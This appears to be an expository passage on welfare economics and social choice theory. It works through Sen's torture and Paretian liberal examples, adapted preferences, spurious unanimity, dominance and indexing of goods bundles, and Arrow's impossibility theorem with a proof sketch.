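Sen published his example against Pareto indifference in 1979. At the start, person 1 is too poor to eat properly, while person 2 is wealthy and has food to spare. The government can either move some of the food to person 1 or leave the food with person 2 and let person 1, who is a sadist, torture person 2. Sen assumes that the utilities accurately measure each person's well-being.

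| | Start | Sharing food | Torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 150 | 150 |

Sharing the food raises both the total and the utility of the worst-off person, so any welfarist who does not favour inequality will call it an improvement. Torture leads to the same utilities, so by Pareto indifference it is as good as sharing the food and therefore also an improvement. Choosing a different W does not help, because any W gives both outcomes the same value, W(70, 80). Sen concluded that we should give up Pareto indifference.

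Blackorby and colleagues reply that our horror of torture comes from knowing that its victims suffer terribly, both at the time and for many years afterwards. The example assumes that torturing somebody can do a hungry man as much good as decent food, and that losing some food is as bad for the rich man as torture. A reasonable government also would not license one named person to torture another. It would need a more general law, and the resulting cruelty would harm many other people.

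The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism in a similar way against what he called "fantastic cases". He argued that ordinary moral principles are meant for everyday use, so a theory need not agree with them about situations nobody is likely to meet. Chang answers that the situations need not be so fantastic, because many small gains can outweigh a few people's suffering. If each member of a hostile majority gains 1 from expelling a minority and each victim loses 1,000, expulsion raises the sum of utilities once the majority is more than 1,000 times as large as the minority. A welfarist who gives priority to the worst-off can avoid that conclusion, but Sen's example is harder to avoid because the sadist starts out poorer than the victim.

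The factual reply weakens the example as evidence, because anyone who pictures a real torture victim is not picturing someone with a utility of 80. But it does not answer the objection in principle, since Pareto indifference applies to every pair of states, however improbable, in which each person has the same utility in both. Blackorby and colleagues defended unlimited domain on the ground that unlikely profiles are a useful test of a rule, so they can hardly dismiss this one as unlikely. Some milder cases are also quite realistic. A man may enjoy seeing a colleague humiliated about as much as he enjoys a good dinner. If paying for the dinner would reduce the colleague's well-being as much as the humiliation would, Pareto indifference treats the two as equally good.

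The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed excluding preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. If person 1's whole gain from torture is excluded, the utilities under torture become (40, 80), which is worse than the start. Most people want this answer, but it ranks two states differently even though everyone is actually equally well off in both. Chang accepts that such a theory is no longer welfarist, since it depends on where utility comes from.

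Censoring utilities can also violate Weak Pareto. Blackorby and colleagues change the utilities under torture to (71, 81), so that both people are better off than with shared food. Anyone who still ranks sharing food higher, as Harsanyi's censored utilities would require, overrides the preference of both people, including the victim.

Someone also has to decide which preferences to leave out. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude all preferences about what other people have or do, including kind ones. He would also exclude tastes that rest on such preferences, which Chang thinks goes too far. If environmentalists enjoy recycling because of their moral convictions, a government that ignored this enjoyment would see their effort as a waste and try to reduce it.

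### Two friends and a film

Sen (1970) raised a separate challenge in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, arguing that individual rights conflict with Weak Pareto. His example was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Blackorby and colleagues adapt it to a violent film, which person 2 wants to see and her friend, person 1, does not. He fears the film would be bad for her character, and she thinks it would help him face the realities of life.

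| Who sees the film | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only person 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only person 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Nobody | 3 | 1 |

Going to a film seems a private matter, so suppose that two people each have the right to decide whether to go when the other stays at home.

1. Person 1 prefers that nobody goes to going alone (3 against 2). By his right, it is socially better that nobody goes than that he goes.
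2. Person 2 prefers going alone to nobody going (2 against 1). By her right, it is socially better that she goes than that nobody goes.
3. Both prefer that he goes alone to her going alone (2 against 1 for him, 3 against 2 for her). By Weak Pareto, it is socially better that he goes than that she goes.

Her going is therefore better than nobody going, nobody going is better than his going, and his going is better than her going. The ranking is circular, so no option is best. Unlike Kaplow and Shavell's theorem, this argument doesn't require continuity or a divisible good.

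Sen concluded that society should sometimes set the Pareto principle aside. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further and treated rights as constraints on what society may choose. Kaplow and Shavell instead give priority to the Pareto principle. Chang reports that they value rights as rules that restrain officials who cannot be trusted to promote welfare.

Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. If the friends exercise their rights, he stays at home, she goes, and their utilities are 1 and 2. If they agree that he will go in her place, their utilities are 2 and 3. Chang, who builds his own theory of fairness on this idea, considers it more liberal than Sen's solution because freedom of contract is itself a liberal right.

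Sen objected that Gibbard always sacrifices personal rights to people's wish to meddle in each other's lives. Chang answers that people give up only their own rights and never lose them because of someone else's wishes. Sen also noted that agreements to give up rights are hard to enforce. A woman might send her friend to a film, for example, but she could not make him watch it. Chang regards this as a practical obstacle, not a reason to doubt that the agreement would be good if it were carried out.

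The case is less clear if one of them refuses the exchange on principle. She may believe that his evenings are none of her business, even though she would be happier if he went. If Ui records how highly she ranks each outcome, her refusal shows that she does not rank the exchange higher, so Weak Pareto does not apply. If Ui measures happiness, as Sen prefers, both would be happier with the exchange, and society violates Weak Pareto by ranking her refusal above it. That overrides a gain in happiness for both, but not a unanimous preference.

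Blackorby and colleagues would let the rights depend on the profile. Suppose neither friend cares what the other does, so the utilities are (1, 1) if only he goes, (3, 3) if only she goes and (3, 1) if nobody goes. The same two rights now rank her going first and his going last, which is compatible with Weak Pareto. Defenders of such rights usually argue, in part, that the choice affects the right-holder much more than it affects others. This is true in the new profile but not in the first one, where his going to the film lowers his utility by 1 and raises hers by 2.

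This removes the contradiction, but it makes rights depend on other people's opinions. The more strongly a person's neighbours disapprove of what she reads, the weaker her right to read it becomes, even though that is when she needs it most. Gibbard's solution is better in this respect, because she keeps the right until she gives it up.

### People who have learned to want little

Sen wrote in 1987 that people in hardship may have "the courage to desire little". They adjust their wishes to what they can get, so a unanimous preference may partly reflect the conditions that a reform is supposed to change.

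Suppose a village can spend a grant on a road or on a school for women. The men each have a utility of 12 with the road and 10 with the school. The women, who grew up with no prospect of an education, each report 11 with the road and 10 with the school. If we apply Weak Pareto to these figures, the village should build the road.

Blackorby and colleagues accept Sen's observation but conclude that the utilities need correcting to reflect what a person would prefer if fully informed and possibly also autonomous. Harsanyi similarly distinguished people's manifest preferences, which may rest on false beliefs or careless reasoning, from the true preferences they would have if they knew the facts and thought clearly.

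Information may not be enough to correct a preference. A woman may know exactly what the school would teach and still not want to go, because everyone around her has always said school is not for women. Suppose that without this pressure the women's utility with the school would be 14. The corrected utilities are then (12, 11) with the road and (10, 14) with the school. The preference for the road is no longer unanimous, and the sum favours the school by 24 to 23.

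This correction adds 4 to the women's utility if there is a school, which changes the total by the same amount as a direct term of 4 for the school itself. As with the subsidy for a mistaken consumer, the two differ if the women think the matter over freely and still want the road, because the correction is then zero and the direct term is still 4. A corrected function also satisfies both Pareto conditions, provided that the conditions refer to the corrected utilities.

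The difference may be small in practice, because an official who wants the school can always claim that truly autonomous women would want it too. If nothing the women say or do could count against this claim, the official has in effect added a direct term.

Sen's own account of well-being relies less on people's wishes and more on functionings, which are the things a person does and is, such as being able to read, and capabilities, which are opportunities to achieve functionings. On this account, the school can make a woman better off even if she never wants it. Blackorby and colleagues point out that a welfarist could use this account too. The welfarist would have to rank all combinations of functionings and capabilities by how good they are for each person, and the school would then count through the women's utilities without a direct term.

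### A duel that both men want

The Pareto conditions discussed so far compare social states, in which all the facts are settled, but governments usually have to choose between policies with uncertain results. The natural extension of Weak Pareto is that if everyone prefers one policy to another, given what they expect from each, society should prefer it too. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, deny that society has to follow a unanimous preference that rests on people's contradicting one another in their beliefs.

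In the example that Gilboa and colleagues use, two men want to fight a duel, and each believes with a probability of at least 85 per cent that he will win. Say that winning is worth 1 to each man, losing is worth −5 and not fighting is worth 0. At 85 per cent, each expects

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1,

so both prefer the duel. But one of them will win and the other will lose, so the total will be 1 − 5 = −4 whatever happens.

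If they instead agreed on the probability p that the first man wins, his expected payoff would be p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5, so he would fight only if p were above 5/6. The second man would fight only if p were below 1/6, so they would never both want the duel.

Mongin (2017), in an article written twenty years earlier, called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The men disagree about which outcome is good and which is likely, and the two disagreements cancel out. As Qu summarises the argument, the unanimity is spurious because the men cannot both be right. By contrast, when someone who likes apples trades with someone who likes pears, both can gain without either being mistaken.

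Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto condition only to choices where people share the same relevant beliefs. Society can then use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. With equal weights, it would assign each man a 50% chance of winning and value the duel at −4, so it would prefer that they not fight.

The restriction also excludes some agreements that seem sound. Suppose one farmer puts the probability of a dry summer at 30 per cent and another puts it at 60 per cent, but both would want an irrigation channel at any probability above 20 per cent. Their beliefs differ, so the restricted condition does not apply. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) requires only that some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. A shared belief of 40 per cent would justify both farmers' preference for the channel,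 whereas no shared belief would justify the preferences of both duellists.

People may also agree on a probability only because each lacks information that another has. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this "complementary ignorance". For example, suppose a footbridge will collapse if both of its ropes are frayed, and each rope independently has a 10 per cent chance of being frayed. One villager has seen that the left rope is frayed, and another has seen that the right rope is frayed. Each puts the chance of a collapse at 10 per cent and is willing to cross, although between them they know enough to conclude that the bridge will collapse. Because their stated probabilities are identical, the crossing would be approved under both versions of the restricted condition.

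*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people with imprecise beliefs, who use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Even if they all use the same set, a version of the Pareto principle for incomplete preferences is incompatible with respecting their tastes.

### Would any of this save the forest?

The forest function ranks keeping the forest above felling it, even when both people would gain 1 from felling it. A defender of the direct term might hope that one of Sen's or Mongin's arguments justifies overruling both people.

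The duel justifies restricting Weak Pareto when people's beliefs conflict. That restriction would apply if both people wanted to fell the forest because each was sure that he alone would get the timber contract. It does not affect Kaplow and Shavell's theorem, because in their proof everyone receives the extra money for certain. Adapted preferences justify correcting the utilities, and both Pareto conditions can then remain in force. If the two people are indifferent to trees only because they have never been able to visit any, the forest should count for what it would be worth to them if they had been able to.

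The film example justifies limiting Weak Pareto only if people's rights should hold even when they would rather give them up. If people can waive their rights, or if the rights depend on the preference profile, Weak Pareto needs no limit. Even a strict right over one's private life would not obviously cover a forest, and these two people would gladly give up any claim to it for the money.

Of these cases, only torture gives a reason to reject Pareto indifference itself, which a social welfare function must do if it includes a direct term for the forest. But that reason depends on one person taking pleasure in another's suffering, and nobody in the forest example takes pleasure in anything objectionable. Someone who agrees with Sen about torture cannot dismiss the forest term merely because it violates Pareto indifference, but defenders of the term still have to explain why the forest should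 count for 3.

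## Can bundles of goods be ranked directly when tastes differ?

A forest is preserved or lost for everyone at once, but each person has her own income, schooling and health. Some philosophers would judge how well off people are by these individual goods instead of by their utilities. John Rawls proposed comparing people by their primary goods, which he thought all citizens need whatever they want from life: basic liberties, opportunities, positions of authority, income and wealth. His difference principle allows inequalities in these goods only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Sen objected that the same income does less for someone in a wheelchair than for someone who can walk, and he preferred to compare functionings and capabilities.

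Both proposals appeal partly because some tastes make utility a poor measure of what people are owed. *On Non-Welfarist Social Ordering Functions* (Yoshihara 2008) lists expensive, offensive and adapted tastes. If a man needs champagne to be as content as his neighbour is with beer, a government that equalises contentment has to give him more money, while one that looks only at what the two men have does not.

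### The need for an index

A bundle is a list of what one person has. To rank bundles, we need an index, which gives each bundle a single number or a place in a ranking. If one person has more income and another has more authority, the index has to specify how much authority makes up for the missing income.

Rawls thought the difference principle made this task manageable. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, recounts that Rawls gave basic liberties absolute priority and required them to be equal, so they need no weights. Rawls added that better-off people often have more of every other primary good. Only the worst-off group's bundles then need weighting, and Rawls suggested asking what a representative member of that group would rationally prefer. Arrow was sceptical, writing in 1973 that weighting several primary goods is "in principle as difficult as the problem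 of interpersonal comparability", which the goods were meant to avoid.

In 1990, Richard Arneson presented the problem as a dilemma. If the index weights goods the same way for everyone, people with unusual tastes can complain that society judges their lives by somebody else's idea of a good life. If it uses each person's own weights, it follows their preferences, and the theory seems to turn back into a kind of welfarism.

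Sen suggested comparing two bundles only when all the relevant weights rank them the same way. This "intersection approach" leaves many bundles unranked, but it seems safe to rank a person above someone who has less of every good, since that ranking holds for any positive weights. This principle is called dominance.

### More of everything, but worse for both

Suppose there are two goods, a and b. Person A has utility 3a + b and person B has utility a + 3b. We write a bundle as (a, b), so (4, 1) means four units of a and one of b.

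| State | A holds | B holds | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | 13 | 13 |
| y | (2, 5) | (5, 2) | 11 | 11 |
| y, if they swapped | (5, 2) | (2, 5) | 17 | 17 |

Both people prefer x to y, so Weak Pareto ranks x higher. But if we ignore who holds which bundle, y is better, because its bundle (5, 2) has more of both goods than x's (4, 1), and its (2, 5) has more of both than x's (1, 4).

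No choice of weights avoids this conclusion, as long as they are positive and the same for everyone.

| Weights on a and b | Index of A and B in x | Index of A and B in y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5 and 5 | 7 and 7 |
| 3 and 1 (A's own) | 13 and 7 | 11 and 17 |
| 1 and 3 (B's own) | 7 and 13 | 17 and 11 |

In every row, both the sum of the two numbers and the lower of the two are higher in y. The intersection approach was meant to keep only judgements that all weights support, but here such a judgement contradicts what both people want. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, show more generally that the intersection approach conflicts with the Pareto principle unless everybody has the same preferences.

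The conflict already arises when we ask who is better off, before we rank any states.

1. A is better off in x than in y, because she prefers (4, 1) to (2, 5).
2. A in y is better off than B in x, because (2, 5) is more of both goods than (1, 4).
3. B is better off in x than in y, because he prefers (1, 4) to (5, 2).
4. B in y is better off than A in x, because (5, 2) is more of both goods than (4, 1).

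By transitivity, A in x would be better off than herself. Fleurbaey uses such a cycle to prove that dominance across all bundles is compatible with respect for people's preferences only if everyone ranks the bundles alike. His proof assumes that each person's own preferences are continuous, but not that comparisons between people are. *Liberal resourcism* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion about theories in which people's own views of a good life determine which of two bundles is better for them.

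The weak point is dominance, because having more of every good than A does not show that B is better off. B's (5, 2) in y contains more of both goods than A's (4, 1) in x, but the mix suits him badly. He would gladly exchange it for (1, 4), which A considers far worse than her own bundle.

One could reject Weak Pareto instead, but the example gives little reason to. The extra goods in y would make both people better off if they swapped, but in y they have not swapped. The case for dominance is stronger if A cares little about b only because she has learned to do without it. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, also see a role for comparing bundles directly when preferences are unknown or when it would be wrong to use them. A black market in kidneys shows what poor people would accept for a kidney, but they doubt we would want to use this information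 to assess welfare.

### Worst-off groups, transfers and living standards

Allan Gibbard had examined the difference principle itself much earlier, in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979), where he complained that Rawls gives no adequate directions for constructing the index. Fleurbaey counts him among those who showed that redistribution rules based on dominance conflict with the Pareto principle. The table of weights shows why. Under every set of weights, the person with the lower index has more in y than in x, so the difference principle selects y although both people prefer x. This argument compares only two states and does not need continuity. It needs transitivity only because any index puts all bundles in a single order. Gibbard's own version of the difference principle replaces the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities.

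Fleurbaey and Trannoy consider transfers from a person who has at least as much of every good as another, and more of some. It seems that giving some of this surplus to the poorer person cannot make society worse, provided the giver does not end up with less than the recipient. They prove that this principle conflicts with Weak Pareto whenever two people have different tastes. The same A and B can illustrate the proof.

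| State | A holds | B holds | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | 10 | 12 |
| q | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | 11 | 9 |
| r | (3, 3) | (1, 3) | 12 | 10 |
| s | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | 9 | 11 |

In p, B has as much of a as A does and more of b. Moving one unit of b to A gives q, so q is at least as good as p. In r, A is richer, and moving one unit of a to B gives s, so s is at least as good as r. But both people prefer p to s and r to q. So q is at least as good as p, p is better than s, s is at least as good as r, and r is better than q, which makes q better than itself.

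This proof requires transitivity, but it does not require the social ranking to be continuous or complete, so leaving some states unranked would not solve the problem. Following Weak Pareto wherever it applies and using the transfer principle only elsewhere would not solve it either. In both transfers one person gains and the other loses, so Weak Pareto does not apply to either, and the cycle remains.

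The total supplies of the goods differ between the two pairs of states. Fleurbaey and Trannoy find that the two principles are compatible when there are only two people and total supplies are fixed. With three or more people, the principles conflict even when the totals are fixed.

Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, set dominance against minimal relativism, a condition much weaker than the Pareto principle. Minimal relativism requires only some respect for differences between people's evaluations or between their communities' norms. Fleurbaey describes its core as allowing one bundle to be better than another for one person and worse for someone else. In our example, (4, 1) is better than (2, 5) for A and worse for B.

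To get a contradiction, we can give each of them a little extra:

1. B with (4.1, 1.1) is better off than A with (4, 1), by dominance.
2. A with (4, 1) is better off than A with (2.1, 5.1), since the extra 0.1 of each good does not change her preference.
3. A with (2.1, 5.1) is better off than B with (2, 5), by dominance.
4. B with (2, 5) is better off than B with (4.1, 1.1), again because the extra is too small to matter.

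These four comparisons form a cycle, which violates transitivity. The general argument also needs continuity, so that a small enough addition leaves both people's rankings unchanged. If dominance also implies that two people with identical bundles are equally well off, no addition is needed, and transitivity is enough without continuity.

Sen might reply that capabilities are opportunities, so we should compare the sets of bundles people can choose from. People with the same set can then choose different bundles, and treating them as equally well off seems less paternalistic. But Fleurbaey shows that the same conflict arises with sets. If each person may choose a bundle from the first example or anything smaller, each will take the whole bundle, and the earlier cycle returns. A badly composed set of options harms people less than a badly composed bundle, but they still have preferences about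 which options they get.

### Limiting the comparisons

The transfer principle causes no trouble among people with the same tastes. If everyone had A's tastes, Fleurbaey and Trannoy could satisfy both that principle and the Pareto principle by adding up everyone's utility, measured by one suitable function. In a mixed population, we could therefore restrict the transfer principle to people with the same tastes. This would remove the contradiction between A and B, because the principle would no longer compare them. But few people have exactly the same tastes, so it would apply to very few transfers.

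We can also compare people with different tastes if we limit the bundles. For example, anyone with (3, 3) could count as better off than anyone with (2, 2). Bundles with equal amounts of a and b lie on a ray, and of any two bundles on it, one has more of both goods. Everyone therefore ranks these bundles the same way, so the cycles, which need bundles that people rank differently, can't arise. A curved path also works, as long as all goods increase together along it. Fleurbaey shows that if the index is to respect everybody's preferences, whatever they are, dominance can apply only within a set where one of any two bundles has at least as much of every good as the other.

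None of the bundles in x and y is on this ray, but the equivalence approach uses people's own preferences to connect them to it. The approach goes back to work by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler in 1978. For each person, we find the bundle on the reference ray that she likes as much as her own, and use its size as her index. A gets 3λ + λ = 4λ from the bundle (λ, λ), so her 13 in x is equivalent to λ = 3.25, and her 11 in y to λ = 2.75. B's numbers are the same.

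Each person's index is now higher in x, so a social ranking that rises with both indexes agrees with Weak Pareto. But dominance no longer holds in general. In y, B has more of both goods than A has in x, yet his index is 2.75 and hers is 3.25. The approach can also reject a transfer that looks fair. In p, the indexes are 2.5 for A and 3 for B. In q, B has given up a unit of b to make their bundles equal, and the indexes are 2.75 for A and 2.25 for B. A government that cares most about the lower index would keep the unequal bundles.

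Somebody also has to choose the reference ray, and this choice can determine who counts as worse off.

| Reference bundle | A's index in x | B's index in x | A's index in y | B's index in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| (3, 1) | 1.30 | 2.17 | 1.10 | 1.83 |
| (1, 3) | 2.17 | 1.30 | 1.83 | 1.10 |

In every row, x ranks above y for both people. But with (3, 1) as the reference, A is worse off than B in x, because she likes this mix so much that a small amount of it is as good to her as what she has. With (1, 3) as the reference, B is worse off than A in x.

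For income taxes, Fleurbaey and Maniquet discuss whether the index should favour people who dislike work more than others do or people who dislike it less. Suppose two people work full time for 100. The first would be just as happy with 40 and no work, and the second with 80 and no work. If the reference is a life without work, the first person counts as worse off, with 40 against the other's 80. If the reference is full-time work, the two count as equally well off.

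The equivalence approach does little to make schooling count for people who do not value it. Because it satisfies Pareto indifference, it has no direct term for schooling, and views about which goods matter can affect only the choice of the ray.

The index also depends on how people rank bundles that nobody has. If A came to like (4, 1) only as much as (3, 3), her index in x would fall from 3.25 to 3 and she would count as worse off than B, even if she still held the same bundle, got the same utility from it and preferred it to (2, 5).

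Fleurbaey explains why an index of well-being must give up at least one of three properties: it respects each person's preferences, it uses only the utility that people get from the bundles they hold, and it uses only the order of each person's utilities. Under the first two, people with equal utility numbers must be equally well off. But if only the order matters, we can rescale each person's numbers until any two people's numbers match, so everybody who has some goods must always be equally well off. Arneson's dilemma allows only two solutions, disregarding preferences or comparing utility numbers. The equivalence approach instead respects preferences and uses only their order, but it uses information beyond the bundles people hold.

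Fleurbaey argues that this extra information is relevant to fairness. In p, for example, an equal share of all the goods would be (3, 2). A prefers that share to her own bundle, while B prefers his own. This seems a good reason to say that society treats A less well than B, even though neither holds the equal share.

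## What does Arrow's theorem rule out, and do goods help?

People weigh goods differently, which is a problem for any index of them. Under majority voting, nobody has to weigh the goods for anyone else. Each person ranks the options, and a majority decides between any two. But majorities can be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Arrow proved that every other way of combining rankings also has some flaw.

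### Condorcet's cycle

In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Roberts (2006) associates the best-known example with the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about voting in 1785. Suppose three villagers must decide whether a piece of land should be a forest, a pasture or a quarry.

| | Villager 1 | Villager 2 | Villager 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | forest | pasture | quarry |
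| Middle | pasture | quarry | forest |
| Worst | quarry | forest | pasture |

Villagers 1 and 3 prefer the forest to the pasture, villagers 1 and 2 prefer the pasture to the quarry, and villagers 2 and 3 prefer the quarry to the forest. Whichever option the village chooses, a majority would prefer one of the other two.

If the village votes on two options at a time, the order of the votes determines the result. If it first votes between the forest and the pasture, the forest wins and then loses to the quarry. If it starts with the pasture and the quarry, the pasture wins and then loses to the forest. Arrow pointed out that deliberative bodies normally vote this way. He saw the same pattern in the US Congress, which had been choosing among no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

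Cycles can be uncommon. Three voters who rank three options without ties can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and only 12 of them lead to a cycle. But a rule that has to work for every profile must rank the options in those 12 too.

Arrow knew of a similar problem in economics. Nicholas Kaldor had proposed choosing state x over state y if payments between people in x could make everybody better off than in y, even if nobody makes the payments. Tibor Scitovsky found that x and y can each pass this test against the other. Arrow wanted to know whether any method could avoid such inconsistencies.

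### Six conditions that cannot all hold

Arrow set out his theorem in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) and revised it in 1963. The theorem concerns rules for combining the preferences of a finite group of at least two people, and it has six conditions.

- There are at least three alternatives.
- Every profile is allowed, so people may rank the alternatives in any order, with or without ties.
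- The social ranking is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Independence: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preference between any two alternatives society always follows, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all six conditions. Its independence condition lets the social ranking of x and y depend only on how people rank the two. This is stricter than the independence condition in the welfarism theorems, which also lets the social ranking depend on utility numbers and on facts about x and y.

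A dictator in this sense need not have power or bad intentions. If a village always copies the ranking of its wisest inhabitant, she is a dictator even if she never asked to be one. The definition also leaves open what society does when she is indifferent between two options.

### The proof

In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) looks for a voter who alone can move an alternative from the bottom of the social ranking to the top, and then shows that she is a dictator. Suppose the first five conditions hold, and pick any alternative b.

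1. If every voter ranks b either first or last, society must also rank b first or last, even if the voters are evenly split. Otherwise there would be two other alternatives, a and c, with a socially at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c. Now let every voter move c above a, if it isn't there already. Since b is at one end of everybody's ranking, nobody has to change how they rank b against a or c. By independence and transitivity, a is still at least as good as c. But everyone now prefers c to a, so by Weak Pareto c is above a, which is a contradiction.
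2. Let every voter rank b last, so that by Weak Pareto society does too. The voters then move b from last place to first, one after another, and change nothing else. When all of them have done so, society ranks b first. Some voter must therefore be the first whose move lifts b off the bottom of the social ranking. Call her the pivotal voter. By step 1, her move takes b all the way to the top.
3. Take any alternatives a and c other than b, and suppose that the pivotal voter prefers a to c. Let her place b between them. The voters who moved before her rank b first, those after her rank b last, and all of them may order a and c as they like. Everyone now ranks a against b as they did just before her move, when b was at the bottom, so society puts a above b. Everyone ranks b against c as they did just after her move, when b was at the top, so society puts b above c. By transitivity, a is above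 c. By independence, the position of b makes no difference to this, so society ranks a above c whenever she does.
4. She also decides between b and any other alternative a. If we repeat the first three steps with some third alternative c in the place of b, we find a voter who decides every pair that doesn't include c, and so decides between a and b. But the pivotal voter's move in step 2 reversed the social order of a and b, although nobody else had changed their mind. The voter who decides between a and b must therefore be the pivotal voter herself.

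Majority rule among three voters has no dictator, and step 3 shows why it can produce cycles. The second voter to move b is pivotal. Suppose she ranks the options a, b, c, the voter before her ranks them b, c, a, and the voter after her ranks them c, a, b. These are Condorcet's three rankings. Majorities put a above b and b above c, so a transitive ranking would have to put a above c, which only the pivotal voter wants. But majority rule puts c above a, because the other two voters prefer c, and the result is a cycle.

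### Giving up one condition at a time

Each condition is necessary, because dropping it allows some rule that meets the rest.

| Condition given up | A rule that meets the others | Its drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Three alternatives | Majority rule between two alternatives | It cannot handle a third |
| Every profile | Majority rule, only for profiles where it gives a transitive ranking | It has no answer for Condorcet's villagers |
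| Complete ranking | x ranks above y only if everyone prefers x | It leaves the forest, pasture and quarry unranked |
| Transitive ranking | Majority rule | It can go round in a circle |
| Weak Pareto | A fixed ranking, such as a religious code | It ignores what people want |
| Independence | Borda count | A third alternative can reverse the order of two others |
| No dictator | Society copies villager 1 | Nobody else has a say when she has a strict preference |

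The Borda count gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks it above another alternative. Suppose three voters rank forest, pasture, quarry, and two rank pasture, quarry, forest. The pasture gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points and the forest 3 × 2 = 6, so the pasture wins. The two voters then lose interest in the quarry and switch to pasture, forest, quarry. The forest now has 8 points and the pasture still has 7, so the forest wins, although no voter has changed their mind about whether the forest is better than the pasture.

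Whether this is a defect depends on what the rankings are for. Roberts observes that the Borda count makes sense as an estimate of utilities. If a voter ranks several alternatives between the pasture and the forest, she probably cares more about the difference than if she ranks them next to each other. A utilitarian who knows only the rankings might therefore use the points as a guess at utilities. According to *Information and preference aggregation*, even a small relaxation of independence "opens a floodgate of possibilities" for rules that are efficient and have no dictator.

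### Can facts about goods replace the dictator?

The proof doesn't depend on what a, b and c are. If the forest stands in a but not in b or c, and this doesn't change with people's preferences, every step still holds. So a rule that takes account of the forest still has a dictator if it meets the first five conditions.

The forest can matter when the dictator is indifferent. Suppose society follows villager 1's ranking, but ranks a state with the forest above one without it whenever she ranks the two equally. This rule meets every condition except the one against dictators. The forest can break ties because, as *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* notes, Arrow's theorem assumes Weak Pareto instead of the Pareto indifference that the welfarism theorem assumes.

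Nagahisa and Suga (2018), in *Arrovian Social Choice with Non-Welfare Attributes*, tried to let non-welfare attributes count for more by relaxing transitivity. They group social states that have the same non-welfare attributes and require transitivity only among states from at most two groups. In their example, three states x, y and z differ in whether people are Christians, whether they smoke and whether same-sex marriage is legal. The comparison of x with y depends on religion and smoking, that of y with z on smoking and marriage, and that of x with z on religion and marriage. Ranking x above y and y above z therefore gives little guidance on how to rank x and z.

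This is a plausible reason to relax transitivity, but doing so still leaves a dictator if at most one of the groups consists of a single state. If two or more groups do, one person still decides every pair except those in which both states are alone in their groups. When there is a dictator, the attributes matter only where the dictator is indifferent.

When there are four or more alternatives, independence also prevents the facts from determining who the dictator is, so power could not pass to someone else if the forest burned down. This holds even for the weaker form of independence, which lets the ranking of x and y depend on facts about them. For any two sets of facts, we can construct a third that agrees with the first about x and y and with the second about a and b. Whoever is the dictator under the third set decides both pairs, so he or she must also be the dictator under the first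 two.

Kelsey (1987), in *The Role of Information in Social Welfare Judgements*, modified the theory to include the kinds of information whose absence was commonly blamed for Arrow's theorem, and still proved a very similar impossibility theorem. He took this as a sign that welfare judgements need cardinal utilities, or something like them. Cardinal utilities are numbers whose order and differences both carry information.

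The forest function F = U1 + U2 + 3z depends on such differences. Suppose each person has utility 10 with the forest and 11 without it, so that F ranks keeping the forest higher, by 23 to 22. If we multiply both people's utilities by 10, their rankings stay the same, but F now ranks felling higher, by 220 to 203. A procedure that uses only the rankings has the same input in both cases, so it cannot compute F.

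Giving up Weak Pareto, as a direct term requires, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a government insists on Weak Pareto only when the forest is the same in both states, and suppose at least three states have the forest and at least three don't. Arrow's theorem then applies within the set of states that have the forest, so one person, say villager 1, decides among them. Let x and x′ be two of these states, and let y be a state without the forest.

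- Suppose that some pattern of preferences between x and y would make x socially at least as good as y. Whenever villager 1 prefers x′ to y, we can give everyone that pattern on x and y and have her rank x below x′. Society then puts x′ above x, and x is at least as good as y, so x′ is above y.
- Suppose that some pattern would put y above x. By the same reasoning, society then puts y above x′ whenever villager 1 prefers y.

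If both are possible, villager 1 also decides whether the forest stands. If only one is possible, the forest always comes first or always comes last, whatever people want. Roberts likewise finds that without richer information about utility, what people want can't be traded off against other facts. He shows that a separate weight for each state can be added to the sum of utilities if an independent yardstick fixes the utility numbers.

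### Does the theorem apply to Bergson's function?

According to *The Death of Welfare Economics*, a history of the controversy, Arrow claimed from the start that his theorem had devastating consequences for the social welfare function of Bergson and Samuelson. He seems to have softened this view in the early 1980s. The economist Ian Little and later Samuelson replied that the theorem did not apply to this function, which needs only one profile of individual preferences.

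Arrow's independence condition has no effect with a single profile, because it compares the social rankings of two profiles. An economist can assign utility numbers to the people who exist, add them up and get a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies Weak Pareto. This ranking may match one person's preferences exactly, but it doesn't have to.

In 1976 Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, answered with versions of the theorem for a single profile that replace independence with neutrality. Neutrality requires society to rank w against z the same way as x against y if each person does.

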